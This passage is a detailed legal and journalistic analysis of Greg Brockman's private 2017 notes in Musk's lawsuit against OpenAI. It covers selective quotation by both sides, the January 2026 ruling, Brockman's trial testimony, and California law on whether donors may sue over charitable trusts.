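Musk's lawyers obtained the notes through discovery, in which each side of a lawsuit can require the other to hand over relevant documents, and questioned Brockman about them under oath in 2025. The public learned of the notes only in January 2026. Heath (2026), in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, wrote on 16 January that thousands of pages of evidence had become public the week before, including part of Brockman's sworn testimony. Gonzalez Rogers quoted several entries in the January ruling. Swift (2026), in *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk*, judged five days later that the notes were likely to be a major problem for OpenAI and Microsoft.

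Brockman's private notes matter so much because a broken promise is not in itself fraud, since people may change their minds or circumstances may change. Musk had to show that the others did not mean what they said when they said it, and direct evidence of that is rare. A defendant who testifies about his intentions already knows which answer will help him. Brockman wrote these notes more than six years before Musk first sued, and he had no reason to expect that Musk would read them.

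Because Brockman was writing for himself, he had no reason to explain what he meant. He left out the subjects of sentences and the background to his decisions, and both sides later filled the gaps in ways that suited them. The notes are also much better evidence about Brockman than about Altman, whose thinking appears only as Brockman recorded it.

### September 2017: getting away from Musk, and $1 billion

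The earliest disputed lines date from the negotiations over who would control a for-profit OpenAI. The January ruling, published on FindLaw as *Musk v. Altman*, quotes Brockman as writing that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon". He asked himself whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick, then wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He added that accepting Musk's terms would destroy the founders' ability to choose, though he thought they might be able to overrule Musk, and would also destroy "the economics".

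It is unclear exactly when Brockman wrote this. Gonzalez Rogers dated the entry to September, while Local News Matters, which covered the trial, dated the $1 billion question to August. *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (Atkins, 2026) reported that Brockman wrote it days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, which would place it in late September.

The order of events affects what Brockman's words suggest. Until 20 September the founders were openly bargaining over shares in a for-profit, so it would have been natural for Brockman to compare Musk's offer with the alternatives. After 22 September, when Musk had been told that Brockman wanted to continue with the nonprofit, the same question would suggest that Brockman was still thinking about a for-profit. His references to Musk's terms and to Musk as leader fit the earlier period better. But on 20 September Musk had told the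 others that they could do something on their own, and Brockman may have had that in mind when he wrote about a chance to get out. Atkins's order of events is possible, but the quoted words do not establish it.

Musk was partly aware of Brockman's interest in money. In their email of 20 September, Brockman and Sutskever admitted to him that the prospect of a financial return had made them less willing to challenge him. The entry adds the figure of $1 billion. Under the share table being discussed, Brockman would have held about 11% of the company, so OpenAI, which was then funded mostly by donations, would have had to be worth roughly $9 billion for his stake to reach that amount.

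### What Musk quoted from 6 November, and what he left out

By early November, the talks about a for-profit had collapsed. Musk was pressing the others to merge OpenAI into Tesla, and they were deciding what to tell him. In his court filing, Musk said that his co-founders "secretly had other plans" and that Brockman worried privately about concealing them. In its January post, OpenAI printed longer extracts from the entry beside the filing's quotations.

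| Words Musk's filing quoted | Nearby words it left out |
|---|---|
| "we truly want the b-corp" | "it's not super clear how we get there" |
| "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit" | "right now we have these concerns, we want to see the fundraising landscape" |
| "we weren't honest with him in the end" | "just without him" |
| "that'd be pretty morally bankrupt" | "definitely the best this meeting could have gone" |

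Brockman wrote the first line, about wanting the B-corp, after breakfast with Sutskever and recorded it as the conclusion they had reached. Earlier in the entry, he described Sutskever as having some preference for a B-corp but no fixed views, and as someone who could be happy in a nonprofit. Altman said he cared most about keeping Brockman and Sutskever motivated, and that they should all work out a B-corp if a nonprofit would make the two unhappy. Altman also wanted Musk to stay on board and hoped to avoid a war with him.

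Later in the entry, Brockman ranked their options. His first choice was a B-corp with an "appropriate control structure", his second was a nonprofit with a lot of funding, and his last was "us quitting and doing our own thing". OpenAI argues that this was a preference rather than a plan, and the list supports that. People who have secretly settled on a for-profit do not usually rank a well-funded nonprofit second. But the second option depended on donations they doubted they could raise, and Musk had wanted a guarantee in September that they would not do the third. If the fundraising failed, they could only choose the for-profit or leave.

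OpenAI also says the preference was not a secret, because Brockman and Sutskever had shared their thinking with Musk and his key staff. Its one concrete example is an October conversation with Zilis about whether a B-corp *with* Musk was still possible. It gives no example of anyone telling Musk that the two men might want one without him.

Musk's side relied most on a passage in which Brockman wrote that he did not want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they were doing a B-corp three months later, "then it was a lie". This is also the passage that context changes most. In the next paragraph, Brockman worked out that they would instead tell Musk they had concerns and wanted to see how much they could raise. He hoped that two coming projects, a robot hand and software to play Dota 2 in teams of five, would put them in a "totally diff world".

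According to OpenAI, Brockman was deciding how to answer the request Zilis had passed on in October, that they "commit" to the nonprofit on Musk's terms. OpenAI says they did not accept because they thought it would be deceptive to do so and then create a for-profit without Musk's approval. Brockman's repeated use of "committed" fits this account, as does the line just before the passage, about the possibility that Musk would start a competitor. But the published extracts do not mention the extra board seats or Musk's other conditions, so only OpenAI's account links the passage to the October request.

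Even without that link, the passage reads more like Brockman avoiding a false promise than planning one. The same notes record that he and Sutskever then told Musk they wanted more results "in the non-profit and to fundraise there". That statement was true but limited, and it was not a commitment. The weakness in OpenAI's defense is that it answers a narrower charge than Musk made. OpenAI wrote that nobody had ever falsely told Musk they had accepted his terms. Musk was also complaining about the assurances he received in September, before anyone had put those terms to the two men, and about Brockman's statement in January 2018 that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit.

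Brockman's own test gives a mixed result. OpenAI had no B-corp three months after this entry and did not announce its for-profit until March 2019. But Altman was describing a new commercial venture to Microsoft by March 2018, four months after the entry and a few weeks after Musk left the board.

Brockman could not see a conversion happening "without a very nasty fight", and he expected Musk to say, "correctly", that the others "weren't honest with him in the end" about still wanting a for-profit. Musk's filing ended the quotation there, omitting the last three words of Brockman's sentence, "just without him".

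The missing words support OpenAI's general account of 2017, because they suggest that the founders disagreed about Musk's place in a for-profit more than about whether to have one. Musk presented himself as the defender of a charity, which may be why his lawyers stopped quoting where they did. But the full sentence is worse for OpenAI on the question of whether the other founders deceived him. It describes people who still wanted the arrangement Musk believed they had given up, and who wanted to exclude him from it. A little earlier, Brockman had written that "the true answer is that we want him out".

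OpenAI's explanation partly confirms this. The company wrote that in early November the others privately considered removing Musk from the board, and that his departure would have made it easier to find a structure for raising capital, because his demand for absolute control was blocking one. That explains why they wanted him gone, but not why Brockman wrote that Musk would "correctly" accuse them of dishonesty. Brockman was imagining a future quarrel, so the line does not amount to a confession to a lie already told. It is still hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that Musk knew what they wanted.

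Brockman wrote the phrase "morally bankrupt" after meeting Musk, but his account of the meeting is friendly. Musk warned him that raising money would be very hard. Musk had courted Bill Gates, who had not even stopped by the office, and he complained that he had not expected to provide 70% of the cash. But he encouraged them to try. He offered to give new donors any fancy title they liked and to reduce his own, and said that if Brockman's side succeeded, he wanted to learn from them. Brockman came away with the goal of outperforming Musk at something Musk was great at.

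Brockman then recorded "another realization", that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting it to a B-corp without Musk. Musk's filing placed this line directly after the two about lying and honesty, as another example of Brockman worrying about concealment. In context, it is closer to a resolution. Brockman had considered getting rid of Musk, but Musk had just treated him generously, and he concluded that it would be wrong. OpenAI cites another line from the same entry, in which Sutskever felt that they "morally should not be kicking elon out" and should try to make the nonprofit work.

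The entry still helps Musk in one respect, because it shows that Brockman recognized a moral objection to converting OpenAI without Musk's involvement. Sixteen months later, OpenAI announced a for-profit in which Musk had no part. OpenAI answers that he had left by choice by then and had said he supported its efforts to raise billions. Brockman's wording is also of limited use in defending a charity, because he wrote about stealing the nonprofit *from Musk*. Under charity law the nonprofit did not belong to Musk, and his lawyers had to prove a betrayal of its purpose.

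OpenAI made its own selection from the notes. One extract has a marked omission between Brockman's prediction of a nasty fight and his account of the meeting with Musk. The post also quotes the ranked list and Sutskever's moral objection as isolated phrases. The longer text corrects Musk's version but is not the complete entry.

### "Making the billions"

The January post does not discuss an entry Brockman wrote a few days later. Under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions" and that "we've been thinking that maybe we should flip to a for profit". Gonzalez Rogers quoted both lines at the end of her account of his files.

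The quoted words do not show whose money Brockman meant. At trial it was easy to read the first line beside the $1 billion question and conclude that he wanted to be rich, but he may have meant money for OpenAI. In the entry for 6 November, Zilis had asked him how he was going to "raise the billions in the non-profit", so the billions he had been worrying about that week were OpenAI's.

The second line is more damaging because it shows Brockman considering the alternative within days of he and Sutskever telling Musk that they would try to raise money for the nonprofit, before the fundraising could have succeeded or failed. OpenAI says they had decided to try this "for a time to see what was achievable", which leaves room for doubts, and "maybe" shows that Brockman was still undecided. But if Musk believed they had committed to the nonprofit, this entry is good evidence that he was mistaken.

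### How the judge used the notes in January 2026

Nobody disputed that the entries were genuine. In the January ruling, Gonzalez Rogers noted that the parties might disagree about how to frame such facts but not about their existence. She set out what the founders had told Musk, followed by what Brockman had written privately, so that readers could compare the two.

The judge used the notes only to answer OpenAI's argument that the statements of late 2017 and early 2018 were not the kind of factual misrepresentation that can support a fraud claim. She wrote that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive" Musk about keeping the nonprofit structure, which means only that a jury might reasonably take that view. She did not rely on them when she considered whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust. That question depended on the terms he had attached to the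 money, and he had given most of it before Brockman wrote any of these entries.

Her reading was generous to Musk in two places. In her account of the facts, she quoted Brockman as writing that saying he was committed would be a lie if they were doing a B-corp three months later. In her analysis, she dropped that condition and wrote that Brockman could not say he was committed because that would be "a lie". The shorter version makes him sound as if he already knew the statement was false. She also wrote that by the time of the "morally bankrupt" line, Brockman and Altman had told Musk that they "remained committed" to the nonprofit structure. But in the record she cited, Altman was "enthusiastic" and Brockman said he "would like to continue".

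Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff told Bloomberg Government that the ruling confirmed there was "substantial evidence" of knowingly false assurances. OpenAI called the suit baseless. At a hearing, the judge had said that part of the case depended on whether a jury would find the witnesses credible, Heath reported. Brockman would therefore have to explain his notes to a jury in person.

### Brockman's explanations at trial

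Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, called Brockman to the stand on 4 May 2026. The fraud claims were no longer part of the case by then, so Molo no longer needed the notes to prove a lie in the strict legal sense. He used them mainly to show Brockman's motive, which was relevant to whether Brockman had betrayed the charity and whether he deserved to keep what he had gained.

Musk's side had called Brockman as a witness, so he faced hostile questions before his own lawyer, Sarah Eddy, could take him through his story. The Verge's *OpenAI’s president does ‘all the things,’ except answer a question* likened his manner to a high school debater's. He objected to Molo's characterizations, corrected him when he read evidence aloud, and asked to see his own sentences in context. The Verge judged that the journal had helped Musk's case more than any witness so far, with Brockman a close second.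 Local News Matters found Brockman generally calm and precise. Both accounts may be right, since asking for context was a reasonable response to selective quotation but could also look evasive.

Molo began by asking about Brockman's wealth. Brockman agreed that his stake in OpenAI was worth close to $30 billion and that he had put in no money to get it. Newsday reported the company's valuation as $852 billion, which would make his stake about 3.5%. Under the deal the founders discussed in 2017, he would have had 11% before any dilution by later investors.

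Molo then turned to the $1 billion question. Brockman said he had meant that such a sum would make the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. Molo pointed out that Brockman had received thirty times as much. Molo got Brockman to confirm that he owed a legal duty to the nonprofit, then asked whether he had given back the other $29 billion. Local News Matters reported that Brockman struggled to answer directly before conceding he had not, and called this Molo's strongest moment. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) took its headline from the exchange.

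The exchange was more dramatic than informative about what Brockman intended in 2017. He could not have foreseen OpenAI's value in 2026, and he could have wanted to be rich and been honest about it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he told the court there was no sign, when he received his stake in 2018, that OpenAI would ever succeed financially. He also argued that the nonprofit had done far better than he had, since its stake was now worth as much as $200 billion, nearly seven times his. The exchange was more relevant to the question of enrichment, where what he ended up with mattered as well as what he had planned.

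Some of Brockman's other answers were harder to reconcile with the record. SiliconANGLE reported that he said Musk had stopped donating by 2017, although Musk paid OpenAI's rent until September 2020. Brockman also said the founders had agreed from the beginning to have a for-profit arm. Musk had suggested something similar in November 2015, but OpenAI began without one, and Brockman was still debating in his notes two years later whether to have one.

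Molo also asked Brockman several times whether his conduct had made him "morally bankrupt", citing, among other things, his failure to donate $100,000 to OpenAI before he obtained a stake worth billions, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*. Brockman said he did not think so. The same report describes questions about his loyalty to Altman. OpenAI had initially paid Brockman partly through a $10 million stake in Altman's family office, and he testified that Musk did not learn of it until he asked in 2017. That fact came from emails, but it gave the jury another reason to question how open Brockman and Altman had been with Musk.

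Brockman said that in the "morally bankrupt" entry he had been thinking about voting Musk off the board. *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company’s For-Profit Pivot* reported that he believed doing so would have served the mission, but that "it would be hard to look at yourself in the mirror". Elizabeth Lopatto, who covered the trial live, connected this testimony to Sutskever's objection in the same entry to "kicking elon out". By Brockman's account, he and Sutskever decided against removing Musk because it felt wrong personally, though right for the mission.

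Brockman's explanation fits the entry, since he had written a few paragraphs earlier that he wanted Musk out. But it is incomplete, because the sentence goes on to mention converting to a B-corp without Musk. Musk sat on the board and could have fought a conversion, so removing him would have been the first step toward one. Brockman testified about refusing to remove Musk but said less about the conversion that would have followed.

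Brockman also told the jury that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit (Yuan, 2026, *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*). The notes are his best support for this, since they show him deciding against making that commitment and choosing other words. They also show that he knew why the wording mattered. He expected that if OpenAI later became a for-profit, Musk would say they had not been honest with him, and he thought Musk would have a point.

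## OpenAI's January 2026 post, "The truth Elon left out"

OpenAI published "The truth Elon left out" on 16 January 2026, the day after Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to a jury and the same day Musk asked for up to $134 billion. OpenAI mentioned neither event in the post. The company accused Musk of cherry-picking lines from Brockman's notes for his latest court filing and described the lawsuit as part of "a broader strategy of harassment" intended to slow OpenAI down and help xAI.

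OpenAI built the post around three comparisons. Each begins with a passage from Musk's filing, continues with a longer extract from the notes his lawyers had quoted, and ends with OpenAI's commentary. Blue marks the words Musk's lawyers used, and red marks words OpenAI wanted to emphasize. One extract comes from a call in September 2017 and the other two from Brockman's notes of 6 November.

This layout lets readers judge the quotations, but they can see only OpenAI's extracts. Two days later, the legal blog post *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk's best evidence* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reported that the notes were under seal, although the judge had quoted parts of them. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had seen more than the public, and had evidently read beyond the excerpts from Musk's lawyers, because she quoted "just without him", which Musk's filing had left out.

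### The September 2017 call

Musk's lawyers wrote that the founders had considered several ideas in 2017, including a for-profit arm, and that Musk had insisted on keeping OpenAI philanthropic. They took the phrase about keeping OpenAI philanthropic from Brockman's notes of a call with Musk and Sutskever. When Brockman asked how much of Musk's time they should plan for, Musk answered that OpenAI was his top priority for the coming weeks because they had to work out how to change its structure.

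| Document | Musk's position as the document gives it |
|---|---|
| Brockman's notes of the call | They had to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and is a "B-corp or C-corp or something" |
| Musk's filing | He insisted that OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor" |
| The January ruling | He insisted "throughout those discussions" that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor" |

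A C-corp is an ordinary American corporation. In the full sentence, Musk was describing what OpenAI should become, but his lawyers made it sound like something he wanted to preserve. Their version is defensible only if "OpenAI" means the project rather than the nonprofit corporation. Musk did want the project to keep a philanthropic character, and his lawyers acknowledged in the same passage that there might be a "new entity". But he was suing because OpenAI had moved its work from a nonprofit into a company, and a reader told that he wanted it to "remain" philanthropic would not guess that he had been planning such a move himself.

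In the January ruling, Gonzalez Rogers went further than the filing by dropping the word "essentially" and writing that Musk had taken this position throughout the discussions, though she cited a single exhibit. The sentence appears in an account of facts she called undisputed unless otherwise noted. In the same paragraph, she wrote that the other three founders seemed to favor a for-profit affiliate while Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla. Her account of 2017 does not mention that Musk had a for-profit registered or sought a majority stake in one.

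OpenAI's post did not criticize the judge, but its comparison undermines her wording at least as much as Musk's. The error probably did not change the outcome, because she sent the charitable trust claim to trial based on Musk's sworn testimony about the terms of his gifts. OpenAI could still use the call notes to challenge that testimony before a jury.

The rest of the call supports OpenAI less well than its commentary suggests. OpenAI wrote that Musk had agreed to "the exact structure OpenAI has today", with both a nonprofit and a for-profit. Musk did say he would not shut down the nonprofit and that it should still exist "in some form". But Sutskever had raised the idea of keeping the nonprofit and adding a C-corp, and found it less appealing because a C-corp would not be "beholden". He preferred a new entity beholden to the mission, and Musk agreed that this sounded better.

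Nobody on the call said that the nonprofit would control the new entity. The board Musk proposed that month reserved no seats for the nonprofit, whereas the Foundation now appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors. The word "exact" is therefore wrong, but the difference does not help Musk, because his own plan would have given the nonprofit less formal power than the structure he was suing over.

OpenAI also wrote that Sutskever, not Musk, suggested that the for-profit should be connected to the mission. Sutskever introduced the word "mission", but Musk had already said that the new entity should be philanthropic and that it was "absolutely vital" not to lose the moral high ground. The notes are too brief to show whether Musk was worried about the mission or about how the change would look.

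### How long the founders agreed on a for-profit

More broadly, OpenAI claimed that it and Musk agreed in 2017 that a for-profit would be the next phase. The record supports this for about ten weeks, from mid-July to 20 September, when they agreed on the direction but not the terms. In March 2024, OpenAI had written that the two sides decided on a for-profit "in late 2017", by which time the talks had collapsed. In December 2024, it changed the date to the summer of 2017, which fits the emails.

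According to Law360, Musk's complaint alleged that Altman and Brockman had tried to turn the nonprofit into a moneymaking venture and "pressed Musk to agree". The call notes are hard to reconcile with this account of a reluctant Musk. He told Sutskever he was "pretty excited" about the plan, offered to sort out the details of the B-corp the next day, and wanted it to happen as quickly as possible. He also said he had never heard of a B-corp until Altman brought it up, which supports his account a little.

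Lovely, in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision*, similarly thought the emails OpenAI had published earlier made Musk "far less sympathetic", because they showed he had known about the change and supported it. But he also thought Gonzalez Rogers had gone out of her way in March 2025 to signal that the challenge to OpenAI's conversion might have merit.

### What Musk said when he left

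According to OpenAI's post, when Musk quit he urged the others to look for their own way to raise billions and put their chance of success without the money at 0%. That account combines two events ten months apart.

The encouragement dates from Musk's farewell to the staff in February 2018, which OpenAI has described in three posts. In March 2024 it wrote that Musk was supportive of their finding a path to billions of dollars, in December 2024 that he said they should pursue the path they saw, and in January 2026 that he encouraged them. The three versions are compatible, but OpenAI cited no recording or minutes for any of them. Musk had warned the others by email on 31 January that unless they fixed things, he would reduce his involvement to "near zero" and publicly distance himself. He said he was leaving because of a conflict with his work at Tesla, according to Legum (2026), in *The humiliating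 cross-examination of Elon Musk*.

The 0% figure comes from an email of 26 December 2018, which OpenAI published in December 2024, in full apart from redactions. Musk was estimating the chance that OpenAI would be "relevant to DeepMind/Google" without a dramatic change in execution and resources. He added that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

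Musk did not recommend a for-profit in that email. But he had told Brockman a year earlier that nobody would donate on that scale, so he can hardly have expected donations to provide billions every year. OpenAI can fairly say that he knew it needed far more money than donors would give and did not tell it to stop looking for more. That is a weaker claim than saying he approved of the company OpenAI later created.

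### Four attempts, and the benefit to xAI

OpenAI called the case Musk's "fourth attempt at these particular claims". In December 2024, it had already described his latest legal filing as a fourth attempt to reframe his claims. By then he had filed a state lawsuit, a federal lawsuit and one amended complaint, so the fourth was presumably his request for an injunction. He amended the federal complaint again in May 2025, but OpenAI still counted four attempts in January 2026.

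Musk had brought two lawsuits over OpenAI's change of structure, but OpenAI counted four by treating revisions of the second as new attempts. OpenAI had better grounds for complaining about the first, a state suit. According to its motion for summary judgment, Musk withdrew that suit on 11 June 2024, the day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it. But the state suit relied on a founding agreement, while the second, federal suit relied more on fraud, so OpenAI's phrase "these particular claims" is also imprecise.

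OpenAI has more evidence that the case served xAI. Musk's company was a plaintiff alongside him, and in his request for an injunction he complained that OpenAI and Microsoft were building a monopoly "now specifically targeting xAI", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. OpenAI also points out that Musk formed xAI on March 9, 2023, and on March 22 signed an open letter calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI argued that since nobody else had a system at that level, he was asking only OpenAI to stop.

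The chronology does not entirely support OpenAI, though. It wrote in the January post that Musk began his campaign of harassment around the launch of xAI, after a split that had seemed amicable. But in September 2020 he had publicly written that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft" and that licensing its GPT-3 model exclusively to Microsoft seemed "the opposite of open". He was making a version of the same complaint two and a half years before he had a competing company to protect. (The comment also helped OpenAI, because it suggested that he had known enough to sue earlier.)

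The claims that went to trial were about the charity rather than competition, but taking tens of billions of dollars from OpenAI would still have helped xAI.

### What OpenAI left out

The most important omission is Musk's email of 20 September 2017, in which he told the others to leave or continue as a nonprofit, and the reassuring replies he received. OpenAI wrote only that negotiations fell through because it would not give Musk absolute control, then moved to October, when Zilis reported that Musk wanted Brockman and Sutskever to "commit" to the nonprofit. Without the September emails, readers cannot tell why Musk was asking for a commitment or that Altman and Brockman had already told him they would like to keep the nonprofit.

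OpenAI had already published the email in December 2024, along with Altman's reply, so it was not hiding it. Musk had also brought the email to court himself, as Fortune (2025) reported, and Gonzalez Rogers had quoted it the day before the post appeared. Even in December 2024, though, OpenAI's summary was selective. It quoted Musk as saying that discussions were over and that his earlier terms were off the table, but left out the sentence in which he mentioned continuing as a nonprofit.

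OpenAI also quoted one of Brockman's emails selectively, much as Musk's lawyers had quoted his notes. To show that Musk quit even though the others had a plan, it quoted a line from 31 January 2018 about a fundraising structure that did not depend on a public offering. It left out Brockman's statement in the same email that OpenAI should "try our best to remain a non-profit", although the judge had quoted that statement the day before.

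The January post does not address open source, the other condition Musk said he had attached to his gifts. OpenAI had useful evidence on this point in an exchange it published in March 2024. Sutskever told Musk that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk replied "Yup".

OpenAI also did not mention that Altman had sent Musk a term sheet for the capped-profit company in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. These facts supported the argument that Musk had sued too late, which won OpenAI the case in May. They were less useful against the accusation that Brockman had been dishonest in 2017, which seems to have been OpenAI's more immediate worry. Altman wrote on X the same day that Musk was "cherry-picking things to make greg look bad", according to Custos.

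OpenAI also made accusations that had little to do with the quotations. It wrote, without citing a document, that Musk asked in early 2017 for a team to help fix Tesla's self-driving program, and that Brockman, Sutskever, Karpathy and another colleague spent significant time on it. If the account is accurate, Musk used a charity's staff to help his own company, but the charity's leaders let him and did some of the work themselves. OpenAI also quoted an unnamed former associate's warning that Musk tends to "vilify people who quit his companies", which readers cannot check.

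### OpenAI's public answers from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's tone had hardened since its first public answer, published on 5 March 2024, five days after Musk sued in state court. In that post, Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and two colleagues wrote that they were sad to be in a dispute with someone they had "deeply admired". OpenAI's lawyers were blunter in court, calling the founding agreement "a fiction Musk has conjured", as Fortune (2024) reported.

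OpenAI's December 2024 post is the most useful of its public answers because it prints many of the emails at length, including passages that OpenAI did not emphasize, some of which help Musk. OpenAI told him "You can't sue your way to AGI", but expressed respect and gratitude.

By April 2025, OpenAI no longer wrote about Musk with respect. Its counterclaims accused him of a "relentless" campaign that included attacks in the press and to his more than 200 million followers on X, harassing legal claims and a "sham bid" for its assets (OpenAI, 2025). The January post repeated the charge of harassment as though it were established, but no court had ruled on it because the judge had postponed the counterclaims to the second phase.

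Each side accused the other of playing to the public. In April 2026, after Musk changed what he was asking for, OpenAI (2026) told the court that his maneuvering was part of "a coordinated PR campaign". It also accused him of trying to "recast his public narrative", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Accuses Musk of 'Ambush' as $100 Billion-Plus Trial Looms* (2026). By the time the trial was under way, OpenAI was running its own campaign, with a web page titled "The truth about Elon Musk and OpenAI". On that page, OpenAI alleged that Musk and his intermediaries had led a smear campaign and that he had coordinated with Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, according to PC Gamer's *Motivated by jealousy OpenAI lashes out at Elon in blog post*.

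On the same page, OpenAI accused Musk of using the lawsuit to attack its nonprofit. The accusation had some basis, because the nonprofit was a defendant on all four claims OpenAI then faced and the only corporate defendant on three of them. But by the trial, Musk had asked that any damages go to the nonprofit.

OpenAI updated the page after the verdict to say that, after carefully weighing all the evidence, "a jury of Californians found against Elon." The update does not mention that the jury decided only that he had sued too late. A reader who knew nothing else about the case would probably conclude that the jury had cleared OpenAI of wrongdoing.

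### Musk's replies before the trial

Toberoff welcomed the January ruling, while Musk talked more about the evidence still to come. Storyboard18 reported that Musk quoted an X post that month giving him a better-than-even chance of winning, and wrote that the testimony and documents would be "mind-blowing". He did not explain in his post why his lawyers had shortened the sentence about becoming a B-corp or C-corp.

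Altman was just as eager in public, writing on 3 February that he was "really excited to get Elon under oath" and calling the prospect "Christmas in April", according to newscontroller's *Sam Altman says he can't wait to get Elon Musk under oath* (2026).

Musk did not formally answer OpenAI's counterclaims until August 2026, after the verdict. He responded to 127 allegations and denied being "incensed" when he left the board, according to MLex's *Musk replies to Altman's US counterclaims about OpenAI breakup, other disputes* (2026). He also pleaded unclean hands, a defense that the party bringing a claim has itself acted wrongly in the same matter.

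### Who quoted selectively

OpenAI proved its charge against Musk's lawyers most clearly with the September call. The lawyers shortened a sentence in a way that changed its meaning on a central point in the case. Bloomberg's *Musk's Trial Against OpenAI Hits Some Rough Spots in First Week* (2026) said Musk set out to tell the jury "a simple tale of betrayal", and the full sentence makes that version hard to sustain. The charge is weaker for the November notes, where the missing context sometimes helps OpenAI and sometimes makes Brockman look worse.

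OpenAI was selective in a different way. It quoted enough of the call to correct Musk's version but left out the messages of 20 to 22 September, which matter more to whether anyone misled him. The call shows what Musk wanted while he still expected to run the company, but his claim of deception depended on assurances the others gave him in the later messages, after he had given up on it.

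## Why the judge sent the claims against OpenAI to trial

In October 2025 OpenAI asked Gonzalez Rogers to reject Musk's four remaining claims against the company, Altman and Brockman without a trial. The claims were breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment, and she sent all four to a jury. Brockman's notes attracted much of the attention, but the judge devoted far more of her order to the older question of whether donors may sue over how a charity uses their money.

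### The hearing and the written order

At a hearing in Oakland on 7 January 2026, the judge told the lawyers, "This case is going to trial", according to The Republic. Reuters' *Musk lawsuit over OpenAI for-profit conversion can head to trial* (2026) reported that she saw "plenty of evidence" that OpenAI's leaders had given assurances about keeping the nonprofit structure. She did not rule from the bench, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won't Shake Musk's Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026), and had not yet decided how to handle one of the claims against Microsoft. She issued the written order on 15 January.

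The judge's remarks at the hearing sounded more favorable to Musk than her written ruling in January. In the ruling, she found only that the evidence conflicted on whether Musk had attached conditions to his gifts and whether anyone had deceived him. That conflict was enough to require a trial.

OpenAI could win summary judgment without disproving Musk's claims, by showing that he lacked evidence for something he would have to prove at trial. Its motion argued that he had to respond with "significant probative evidence". He responded mainly with emails, Brockman's notes and his own sworn testimony. Musk's account of what he intended a decade ago is not strong evidence, because he gave it during the lawsuit and stood to gain from it. But that was for a jury to weigh, because a judge deciding summary judgment may not discount a witness for having an interest in the outcome.

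### Whether a donor may sue

OpenAI argued that Musk had no standing to bring the charitable trust claim even if a trust existed. Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year, the state's supreme court ruled in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* that others with a "sufficient special interest" in the trust, such as trustees, could also sue, partly because it was impractical to leave all enforcement to one official.

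Both sides relied on *Holt*. OpenAI quoted a sentence saying that only trustees, beneficiaries and people with a "reversionary interest" (a right to get the property back) can object. Musk had told the court he had no such right. Gonzalez Rogers cited a different passage, in which Justice Traynor wrote that donors who direct their gifts to particular charitable purposes have an interest in the trust. She acknowledged that this was dicta, a comment that was not needed to decide the case and so does not bind later courts. The *Holt* court also sought to protect charities from "harassing litigation", but she thought its main concern was suits by the general public.

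A California appeals court decided a case closer to Musk's in 2005, *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation*. A donor had endowed a chair in heart and chest surgery at UCLA to support basic research. UCLA accepted the money but did not hire anyone qualified to fill the chair. The donor sued, and the court rejected UCLA's argument that only the attorney general could do so.

OpenAI said that this donor could sue only because its contract took the money away from UCLA if the university broke the terms. Gonzalez Rogers pointed out that the money would have gone to another University of California medical school, so the donor itself had nothing to gain. She thought Musk had kept a similar interest through his right to advise on where his money went. The comparison makes Musk's position look stronger than it was, because the UCLA donor had a contract that set out the conditions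 and the consequences of breaking them, while Musk had emails.

The judge relied most on a change in the Restatement of Trusts, a summary of American trust law. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes the Restatements, which are not statutes but which courts often follow. Under the Second Restatement, from 1959, the settlor could not sue to enforce a charitable trust, but the Third Restatement reversed this in 2012. The Third Restatement justifies the change by society's interest in honoring donors' reasonable expectations and in better enforcement.

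OpenAI replied that no California court had adopted that change, and that a federal judge must apply state law as it stands without predicting how it will change. Gonzalez Rogers answered that *Holt* had made the Second Restatement part of California law, and that California courts had since treated the Third as an update of the Second. In her view, they did not need to adopt the Third phrase by phrase.

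The judge's answer shows that California judges consult the Third Restatement, but she cited no California decision that had applied the new rule to a donor who kept no claim on the money. OpenAI had cited *Patton v. Sherwood* (2007), in which a California appeals court called it well established that such a donor lacks standing. Two federal judges in Los Angeles had also read the UCLA decision narrowly, one of them in 2016, after the Third Restatement had changed. She did not discuss *Patton* or either federal ruling. California law may well be heading toward her reading, but she presented it as more settled than it was.

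She also gave Musk two alternative routes. One was the "special interest" that *Holt* requires, which she found in his status as settlor, his right to advise on the money and the conditions he said he had attached to it. The first reason again depends on the Third Restatement, which treats every settlor as having a special interest. The other route was a California statute on suits over a charity's assets. OpenAI objected that the statute covers only nonprofits incorporated in California and that no court had applied it to one from another state. Gonzalez Rogers thought it was enough that OpenAI had built up its charitable assets, operated and allegedly broken its duties in California.

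Musk had standing to sue only over his own gifts. He had originally brought three claims on the nonprofit's behalf, and any recovery from them would have gone to the nonprofit. The judge dismissed those claims because Musk was no longer a member. OpenAI relied on those rulings in April 2026, when Musk asked the court to direct damages to the nonprofit.

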